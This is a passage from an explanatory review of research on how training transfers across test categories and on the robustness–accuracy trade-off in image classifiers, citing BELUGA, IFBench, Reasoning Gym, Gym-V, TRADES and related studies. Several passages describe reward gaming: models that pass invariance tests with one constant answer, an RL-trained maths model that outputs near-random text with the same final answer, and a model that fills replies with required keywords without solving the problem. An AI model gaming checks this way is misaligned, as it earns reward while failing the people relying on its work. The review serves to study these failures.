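| Sentiment | 72.94 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 |
| Paraphrase | 74.70 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 |
| Reading | 67.58 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 |

In each row, the score falls as the training leaves out more. The numbers for reading are so low mainly because they include the five SQuAD collapses. G also mixes two quantities, and solving the formula for s recovers the pass rates behind it. These are the approximate pass rates for plain fine-tuning on ordinary data followed by the mixture, a configuration that did little harm to ordinary scores:

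| Task | No suite training | Nothing left out | Functionality left out | Class left out | Test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 89% | 72% | 60% |
| Paraphrase | 63% | 97% | 70% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading | 56% | 97% | 58% | 51% | 51% |

A developer who trained on every functionality and tested on fresh items would see scores of 97% on all three tasks. Much of the improvement from training carried over to unseen classes for sentiment, but almost none did for paraphrases. On the reading task, the model scored about 5 points lower on unseen classes than it would have without any training on the suite.

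### Near-identical questions with opposite answers

Leaving fewer categories out of training doesn't always make the test easier. Luz de Araujo and Roth found exceptions where two functionalities in the same class use nearly the same sentences but need opposite answers. For example, some items in the paraphrase suite pair a question with a copy that swaps the two names. The swap doesn't change the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?", because dating is mutual, but it does change the meaning of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?".

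Suppose a model trains on the dating pairs but never sees the lying pairs. All the name-swapped questions it sees are duplicates, so it can learn that swapping the names never matters. It will then pass the dating items and fail every lying item. If the experimenter leaves out both kinds of pair instead, the model has no chance to learn the false rule and does better on the unseen items.

This is negative transfer between two tests that most people would group under the same capability. The cause is a gap in the training data, and adding the missing pairs would probably fill it. Such a gap is also easy to overlook. The published CheckList suite had labelled the lying pairs as duplicates, apparently by mistake, until Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected the labels. With the original labels, a model that had learned the false rule would have passed both tests.

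Something similar can happen without any training. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) describes experiments in which a language model's prompt included written rules for the expected behaviour. One rule was that a single positive word, such as "perfect", counts as positive. When the experimenters left this rule out, models sometimes applied the rule for single neutral words and called the positive word neutral.

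### One answer for everything

An invariance test has no correct answer attached, so a model can pass it by ignoring the input. In BELUGA, the penalty for an invariance test is the cross-entropy between two predictions:

penalty = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k before the input is changed, and qₖ is the probability afterwards. The penalty is zero when the model gives the same answer with complete certainty both times, so a model that is always certain of "negative" has no penalty on any invariance test. The directional tests for sentiment don't correct this, because they only require that the prediction not move the wrong way, and a constant prediction doesn't move.

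For sentiment, only the minimum functionality tests have correct labels. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a model on the suite without these tests, it classified almost all film reviews as negative (95.18%, when only 47.25% were) and almost none of the left-out tests as negative (0.29%, when 43.42% were). For paraphrases, the directional tests also have labels, and leaving out the minimum functionality tests did not have this effect.

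The SQuAD model that fell to 3.82% had also trained on minimum functionality tests, so labels in one part of the suite aren't always enough to prevent such a drop. Those tests use short passages made from templates, whereas the invariance tests use altered SQuAD passages. Some models learned to answer the template questions correctly but returned the first word, a full stop or nothing at all for anything that looked like a real SQuAD passage. This strategy works on the suite but fails on SQuAD itself. Adding ordinary SQuAD questions to the training data supplies correct answers for real passages, so the strategy no longer works during training.

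Large language models can fail in much the same way when training rewards agreement instead of correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training with correct answers, and accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled. But on one of the three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every problem earns the highest possible reward.

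*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses a less extreme form of the problem, in which the model settles on whatever answer to a given question it favoured at the start. One standard countermeasure is to encourage the model to keep trying other answers. The paper proves that if this encouragement treats all answers alike, it can keep the correct answer among the model's attempts but can't correct the model when most of its attempts give the same wrong answer.

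### Instructions that the model never practised

BELUGA's results are now mainly of historical interest, because its BERT models were tiny by current standards and each could do only the task it was fine-tuned for. Current language models learn many tasks, and developers often train them with RL on tasks that a program can check, such as following exact instructions. IFEval, the instruction-following test from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covers 25 kinds of requirement, such as a limit on length.

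Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on the 25 kinds of requirement in IFEval. They built a new test, IFBench, from 58 other kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they also chose difficult requirements for IFBench, so even a model trained for neither test might score lower on it.

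Their training experiments are more informative. They started from a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained it by RL on the IFEval requirements plus 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on some requirements clearly helped with others. But Pyatkin and colleagues designed the 29 new requirements to teach skills that IFBench also measures, such as counting and copying, so in BELUGA's terms the model was tested on new functionalities in mostly familiar classes.

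In another experiment, they trained the same starting model on the same prompts with two methods, RL and preference optimisation. The RL-trained model scored 10 points higher on IFEval, the familiar test (89.65 against 79.67), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar requirements (30.6 against 29.3). IFEval scores alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated RL's advantage on unfamiliar requirements.

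The model could even struggle with new values of a familiar requirement. For instance, when it was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

Pyatkin and colleagues also left whole categories of IFEval requirements out of training, one at a time. Leaving out length or keyword requirements lowered the IFEval score most, whereas leaving out letter case or format barely affected it. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may appear, because they report the score for all of IFEval, and the omitted category is only part of that. The starting model was also weakest on length and keywords, so it had the most to gain from training on them, whereas it already scored 94.2 on format.

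*VerIF* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a similar experiment. A model trained on five types of requirement (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved on most types in IFEval, including some that were not in its training, though it improved more on the types it was trained on.

Neither result rules out harm elsewhere. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. Replies can get worse while the reward goes up. In one example, the prompt asked about a flower shop's profits and added requirements for length, highlighting and certain keywords. The model filled its reply with the keywords, repeated in bold, and didn't solve the problem. The program checked only the added requirements, so the model could earn its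 reward without answering the question, much as BELUGA's models could pass invariance tests without reading the passage.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for the general quality of the reply. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, and the model scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but 30 is far below the earlier IFBench score of 44.6. It's hard to tell how much of that difference came from the second reward, because the model they compared with preference optimisation also scored only 30.6 without it.

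### Whole categories of puzzles and games

Collections of computer-generated puzzles allow a stricter test, because a model can train on one category and be tested on entirely different ones. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 3-billion-weight model on one category at a time. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of training and test category they report. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3. The three losses were small. Scores on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, fell by 2.3 points after training on algebra and by 2.2 after training on games, and scores on games fell by 0.8 after training on logic.

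This looks much better than BELUGA's results for left-out classes, but some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early improvement in training to the model learning the required answer format. A correct answer in the wrong format could count as an error, so a model that learned the format in one category might score higher in every category.

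Results with images are similar. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles both text and images and trained it on six categories of visual puzzles, one category at a time. They kept two puzzles from each category for testing. The table shows how many points the score changed from the untrained model's, with the training category on the left.

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
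|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Of the 30 results outside the training category, 25 are gains. Every kind of training raised scores on cognition and logic, and training on algorithmic tasks or puzzles raised the logic score slightly more than training on logic did. This again suggests that much of the benefit came from something the categories share, possibly a general reasoning habit or just the answer format.

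Geometry is the exception. Training on it lowered the score on puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1 and the score on algorithmic tasks from 3.6 to 2.5. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model can often read a geometry answer almost directly from the picture, and that training taught it to do the same on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. They offer a similar explanation for a model that trained on FrozenLake, a game of careful navigation, and then did worse at the tile game 2048. If they are right, the cause resembles the false rule about swapped names, because a habit that worked in training was wrong for the new task. The explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Each category's score is also based on only two puzzles, so one puzzle could account for much of a loss.

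Meng and colleagues conclude that broad training transfers to other categories, while narrow training can hurt performance on them. Breadth must mean more than the number of tasks, because the cognition category has only 10 and produced the largest total gain, while graphs has 23 and produced a smaller one. They attribute cognition's success to the variety of skills it requires, though they didn't measure that variety separately.

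How much a category gains from training on other categories may also depend on what the model learned in pre-training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science improved readily when a model trained on other subjects. Logic, simulation and questions about tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to pre-training data containing far more mathematics, code and science, so any RL can bring out knowledge the model already has.

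The training method also affects how well a model does on left-out categories. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained on four categories of household tasks in a text-based simulation, including heating an object and putting it somewhere, and tested on two new ones. After standard RL, it succeeded at 58.1% of the tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved placing two objects. A form of RL designed to encourage exploration raised these rates by about 23 and 14 percentage points with the same four training categories. A poor score on a left-out category therefore doesn't show that the training categories contained nothing useful for it.

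These studies suggest that, in large language models, RL on one category of reasoning tasks improves performance on other categories more often than it harms it. However, the transfer tables in *REASONING GYM* and *Gym-V* cover only puzzles, games and mathematics, so they wouldn't show a loss like the Tülu model's 12 points on AlpacaEval.

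## Must a more robust classifier be less accurate?

The older losses in image recognition arose when researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "ship", to withstand barely visible changes made to fool them. Since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether this training must reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Several answers come with mathematical proofs, which don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions about the data.

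### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Most of these studies use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the classifier's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each number to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and then change all 3,072 slightly at once. Each change has a tiny effect, but together they may make the classifier label a ship as a frog, while a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

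The adversary needs a limit, since without one they could replace the ship with a photograph of a frog. The usual limit, ε, is the most that any single number in the picture may change. For CIFAR-10 it is commonly 8/255, or about 0.031. This is an ℓ∞ limit; an ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever the adversary does within the limit. It can never exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary may leave a picture unchanged. Testers can't try every change, so they run strong attacks, and a better attack may later show that robust accuracy is lower than they measured.

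Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far. It looks for the weights that minimise

average over training pictures of [ the largest loss that any permitted change to the picture can cause ]

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. In practice, training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the weights fixed and alters each picture in small steps that raise the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds ε. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them.

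In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without this procedure. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Limit ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20 | 89.64 | 0.99 | 69.92 |
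| 4/255 | 92.20 | 86.54 | 0.08 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 92.20 | 79.57 | 0.00 | 41.93 |

At the usual limit of 8/255, the network lost 12.6 points of standard accuracy and gained 42 points of robust accuracy. Leaving half the training pictures unaltered raised standard accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 4. Robust training doesn't always reduce standard accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training with a limit of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05% and left standard accuracy at about 99.3%.

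Classifiers without any adversarial training show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. According to the curve fitted to its results, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60%. But this comparison can't show what further training would do to any one model.

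### A problem in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem to explain the loss of accuracy. The correct label, y, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier's input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

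With p = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the average falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so a classifier that predicts the label from that sign is right 99.9% of the time.

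Suppose an adversary can move each feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1, but it is twice η. By moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the correct label, the adversary changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses this average falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The adversary can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

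No classifier can combine the features cleverly enough to escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 38% at 98% standard accuracy and to 76% at 96%.

The reason is that the classifier can't recognise an attack. On unaltered inputs, the strong and weak features point to different classes 5% of the time, and the weak features are then right. After an attack, they point to different classes 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then right. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, because the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. If it follows the strong feature in a share s of them, its standard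 accuracy falls by 0.05s and its robust accuracy rises by 0.95s, which is 19 times as much. A standard error of 1% therefore allows s to be at most 0.2, which gives a robust accuracy of 19%. Answering against both kinds of feature when they agree would also raise robust accuracy, but it would lower standard accuracy by 19 times as much.

This proof doesn't depend on how the classifier learned or how much data it had, so neither a bigger network nor unlimited training data would help. It shows that for some problems a more robust classifier must be less accurate, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues think it may be, because a classifier can gain accuracy from many faint patterns that an adversary can easily reverse, and adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on them.

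### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

A classifier can fail on an attacked picture for two reasons. Either it would have got the unaltered picture wrong anyway, or it gets the unaltered picture right but the picture lies so close to the boundary between two answers that the adversary can push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express this as

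robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

where robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy, and ordinary error is 1 minus standard accuracy. The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. If ordinary error fell while boundary error stayed the same, robust error would fall too. A trade-off exists only if the changes that reduce one kind of error increase the other.

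In one example of this trade-off, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50%, but it has no boundary error because its answer never changes, so its robust error is also 50%.

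If the stripes were 100 times wider, the most accurate classifier would also be the most robust. Only about 2% of inputs would lie within ε of a boundary, so its robust error would be about 2%, while the other classifier's would still be 50%. No classifier could reach a robust error of zero, because the stripes would still touch. Robust accuracy can therefore be limited even when there is no trade-off with accuracy, and whether there is a trade-off can depend on how large ε is compared with the scale of the label pattern.

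Zhang and colleagues used the equation to design a training method, TRADES, which minimises the average of

loss(answer to the unaltered picture, correct label) + β × loss(answer to the altered picture, answer to the unaltered picture)

The adversary chooses the altered picture to make the second term as large as possible. That term is small when the classifier gives both pictures the same answer, right or wrong. Like BELUGA's penalty for invariance tests, it is lowest for a classifier that gives every input the same answer, and only the first term prevents this. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. They trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. Results for five of them appear below, in percentages. Subtracting robust accuracy from standard accuracy gives the boundary error.

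| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As β increases down the table, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Increasing β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers standard accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.18. Increasing it from 2 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 3.50 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.42. On MNIST, going from the lowest β to the highest lowers standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

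The table covers only one network and one method, so it doesn't establish a limit on what is possible. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy, both higher than in the last row of the table. Its standard accuracy was still below the 95.29% that the same larger network reached after ordinary training.

### When a shortage of data causes the loss

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that robust training can reduce standard accuracy even when a solution with no standard error and no robust error exists. The paper proves this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its simplest example has three inputs and is easy to follow if each input is given a price.

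Suppose a learner has to work out a shop's prices from its receipts. An apple costs 2, a bag is free and a pear costs 5. The first receipt is for one pear and totals 5. Many price lists fit this receipt, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared prices, so it guesses that apples and bags are free. The second receipt is for one apple and one bag and totals 2. Using the same rule, the learner now guesses that an apple costs 1 and a bag costs 1.

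Both receipts were correct, and the learner's price for apples improved, but its price for bags got worse. If nine customers in ten buy only a bag and one in ten buys only an apple, the average squared error of the predicted totals rises from 0.4 to 1. If apples and bags sold equally often, the error would fall from 2 to 1. The second receipt corresponds to the altered pictures in adversarial training. Its information is true, but the learner fills the gaps in its knowledge with a rule (keep the prices small) that doesn't account for which items customers buy most. A third receipt, for a bag alone, would correct every price.

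More labelled data would therefore remove this kind of loss. Unlabelled data can also reduce it, through robust self-training. In the shop, unlabelled data are baskets without totals, which show that bags are common but not what they cost. From the price lists that fit both receipts, the learner now chooses the one whose predicted totals for these baskets are closest to those it predicted before the second receipt. It estimates 1.80 for an apple and 0.20 for a bag, and its error falls to 0.04. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, the standard error of this method is never higher than that of ordinary training.

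They also tested the method on neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled photographs. It improved both standard and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size, most of all at the small sizes, where adversarial training had done the most harm. This doesn't show that the method matched the standard accuracy of ordinary training.

Evidence is mixed on whether more labelled data makes adversarial training less harmful to standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, and they suggest it could disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Extending either trend to unlimited data is speculative.

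The finite-data explanation shows that accuracy can fall when a classifier becomes more robust even if another classifier could be both accurate and robust. It doesn't refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes that the permitted changes to an input never affect how likely each label is. In their artificial problem, a shift of 0.06 gives the weak features the distribution of the other class.

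The dispute is partly about which assumption fits photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a robust and accurate classifier exists because people still see a ship after the adversary has altered the picture. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If that is right, human vision proves that a robust classifier can be fairly accurate, but not that it can match the accuracy of the best ordinary model.

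### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examines how far apart pictures from different classes are. It defines the distance between two pictures as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. If an adversary can move a picture by at most ε, and pictures from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It can do this by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture, because an altered picture stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other.

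They then measured the distance between the closest pairs of pictures from different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Usual ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest pair in the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
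| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass easily, apart from a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

This conclusion goes too far, because building the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, whereas the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new pictures, but they expect the close pairs to be too rare to matter.

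The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows why this expectation is unsafe. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from it, as many as CIFAR-10 has training pictures. With 10,000 weak features, any two examples with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the 0.12 that the separation test requires. Some classifier would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on those 50,000 examples. Yet on new examples, no classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have a robust accuracy above 19%. A dataset can pass the test whether or not the underlying problem contains an unavoidable conflict.

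The measurements rule out the explanation that these datasets contain many nearly identical pictures with different labels, which no classifier could get right under attack. They also mean that scores on these test sets can't prove a trade-off is inevitable.

The experiments in the same paper are better evidence that training methods partly cause the trade-off. Networks trained with three robust methods, including TRADES and robust self-training, did much better on their training pictures than on test pictures. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. On two datasets, dropout narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both standard and robust accuracy. The networks trained without dropout had therefore not reached the point where one kind of accuracy must fall for the other to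 rise.

### Smaller changes and smaller losses

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) analyse how the tradeoff depends on ε in two-class problems where the classifier can draw any boundary between the classes. They prove a limit on the distance between the boundary with the best standard accuracy and the one with the best robust accuracy. The limit is proportional to ε if the first boundary is smooth and to √ε if it may have corners, so in both cases the distance shrinks to zero as ε does.

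The artificial problem behaves in much the same way. If the adversary can move each feature by only 0.001 instead of 0.06, the mean of the average falls from 0.03 to 0.029, and the classifier that uses it still has a robust accuracy of 99.8%. With a limit of 0.01, this drops to 97.7%. The conflict becomes severe only when ε is comparable to η. Robustness to sufficiently small changes can therefore require almost no loss of accuracy, even in a problem designed to make the two conflict.

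Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on classifiers that are too simple. They cite Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so accuracy suffers when the classifier isn't complex enough. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the accuracy lost by neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible one would not avoid the tradeoff, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because the new one concerns a fixed problem as ε shrinks, while the theorem concerns an ε of at least 2η. The new analysis also assumes that the features vary continuously, while the strong feature in the theorem takes only two values.

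For photographs, the new limit is probably too loose to settle the question. When the boundary is smooth, the limit is proportional to both ε and the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, their product is 3,072 × 0.031, or about 95, but no two pictures can be more than 1 apart by the measure that Yang and colleagues use. Unless the remaining constant in the formula is very small, the limit allows any boundary. The version for finite data also requires an impossibly large number of examples, which for CIFAR-10 would have almost 7,000 digits even under the most favourable condition. Moreover, the distance between boundaries doesn't determine accuracy, since a narrow strip between two boundaries could contain many pictures or none.

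### The size of the gap today

The proofs don't establish how much accuracy robust classifiers lose in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that measures robust accuracy with a standard set of four strong attacks. It compares the standard accuracy of each with published results for ordinarily trained classifiers, including the best one on the same dataset and one with the same architecture. For 94 of the robust classifiers, no published result existed for the exact architecture, so a related one was used. The last column of the table excludes these 94. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

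| Dataset and limit | Classifiers | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary classifier | Gap to the same or a related architecture | Gap to the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
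| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary classifier overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because it includes differences in architecture. The last column isolates that loss best, and the average there is between 4 and 14 points. What looks like a mistake may also have inflated the gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. The most robust classifier on that dataset has a standard accuracy of 75.13%. Bunzel reports that this is 20.21 points below a related architecture, which would therefore have an accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the figure given for the related architecture on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. For a similar network on CIFAR-100, Bunzel gives 80.75%.

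Even the exact matches are not controlled experiments, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' results from publications instead of retraining them, so training recipes differ. About a quarter of the classifiers in the largest group also used extra training data, which could hide part of the accuracy loss. The average also combines classifiers from 2018 to 2024. Two robust classifiers outscored their matches, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, although Bunzel describes the gap as universally negative. One of those matches was a related architecture and the other was an ImageNet network trained with an older recipe, so neither result shows that a classifier became robust without losing accuracy.

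Robust classifiers have improved considerably since 2018. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the network of Tsipras and colleagues had 79.57% standard and 41.93% robust accuracy. The most robust classifier in VanillaBench has 93.6% and 75.28%. Larger networks account for some of the improvement, so it doesn't refute a trade-off at fixed resources, but it shows that the early results were far from the best achievable. Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. But no robust classifier has yet come close to the 99.5% standard accuracy of the best ordinary model. The closest, which mixes the answers of a robust classifier with those of an ordinary one, is 4.27 points below. The theory doesn't settle whether the gap will close.

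Two methods from 2026 try to narrow the gap by training more selectively. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adjust only about 5% of a pretrained network's weights, the ones that adversarial training pushes hardest. On CIFAR-10, one such network was more robust than a copy in which adversarial training had adjusted every weight. They argue that robustness depends on this small set of weights, because setting them to zero in a trained network cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%. But standard accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, and robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. Much of the drop in robust accuracy therefore follows from the drop in standard accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show whether these weights matter specifically for robustness or for classification in general.

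The other method selects pictures instead of weights. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training pictures that the network misclassified even under an attack a tenth as strong as usual. When they weakened the changes to these pictures during adversarial training, robust accuracy hardly changed, and standard accuracy improved at suitable settings. Weakening the changes to the other pictures made the network much less robust. They ran this test on one small network and don't claim to have closed the gap, but the result suggests that adversarial training loses some accuracy without making the network more robust.

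## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Most changes in a classifier's inputs have ordinary causes, such as a new hospital scanner, a wildlife camera being moved to another forest, or fog, rather than an adversary. Researchers have asked whether classifiers that perform better on familiar images also perform better after such changes, and whether training against one kind of change helps with others. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers from about 2018 to 2022, which were small by current standards and often trained on a single dataset.

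### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

The axes use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the top end, where gains are harder, so going from 98% to 99% covers about ten times the distance of going from 50% to 51%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for on this scale.

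| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photos, 2002–2013 | Satellite photos, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
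| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lose accuracy on the shifted pictures, but by a predictable amount. The trend in the last row fits the data much more loosely than the others, although Miller and colleagues list it among their precise trends.

The line also holds within a single training run. Networks tested after every pass through the training data moved along it as they improved, so for these shifts, more training of the same kind helped on both familiar and shifted pictures.

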